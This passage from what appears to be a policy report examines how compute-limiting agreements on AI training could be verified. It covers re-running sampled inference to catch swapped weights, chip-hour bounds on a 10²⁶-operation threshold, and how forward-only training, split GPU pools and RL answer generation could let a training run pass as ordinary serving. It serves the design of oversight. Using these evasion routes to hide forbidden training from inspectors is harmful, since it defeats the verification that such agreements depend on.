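Re-running a sample of the declared inference is another way to detect changed weights. If the operator claims to have served the approved model but used a perturbed one, the token probabilities will differ. The verifier has to distinguish that change from the small differences caused by GPUs adding numbers in different orders. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these small differences, but say that many of the technologies in their report still need to be built or tested against determined opponents.

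### Counting computation instead

A rule that counts all computation doesn't need to distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues point out that the number of chips, their speed and the rental time set an upper limit on how much a customer can have computed. They estimate that a 10²⁶-operation run would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their full speed. (At 34% of the rated 16-bit speed, about 38,000 would be enough.) A customer with far fewer chip-hours can't have reached a 10²⁶-operation threshold with any algorithm.

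The threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore applies to forward-only runs as it does to any others, but the published ones are far below it. The largest EGGROLL run on a language model used at most about a seventy-thousandth of that amount.

An agreement that caps training but allows unlimited inference is more vulnerable, because someone has to decide which computation counts as training. Compute accounting can help if the operator declares every job and a verifier re-runs a sample. The verifier adds up the confirmed work and checks whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. Without those checks, an inspector could mistake the forward passes of a tuning run for ordinary serving.

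Reinforcement learning had already made it difficult to tell training from inference. In the ESSA comparison, generating answers took about half of each GRPO step, and the backward computation took only a tenth. Developers can also generate the answers on one set of GPUs and update the model on another. A classifier would correctly label the work on the first set as inference, although it is part of a training run.

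Scher and Thiergart foresee a similar problem if developers spend most of their computation generating synthetic data for later training. An evolution strategy goes further by removing the backward pass altogether, so a monitor would not find one even if it watched every GPU in the run. An agreement meant to cover reward training would therefore have to count the computation used to generate and score the answers, whichever algorithm updates the weights.
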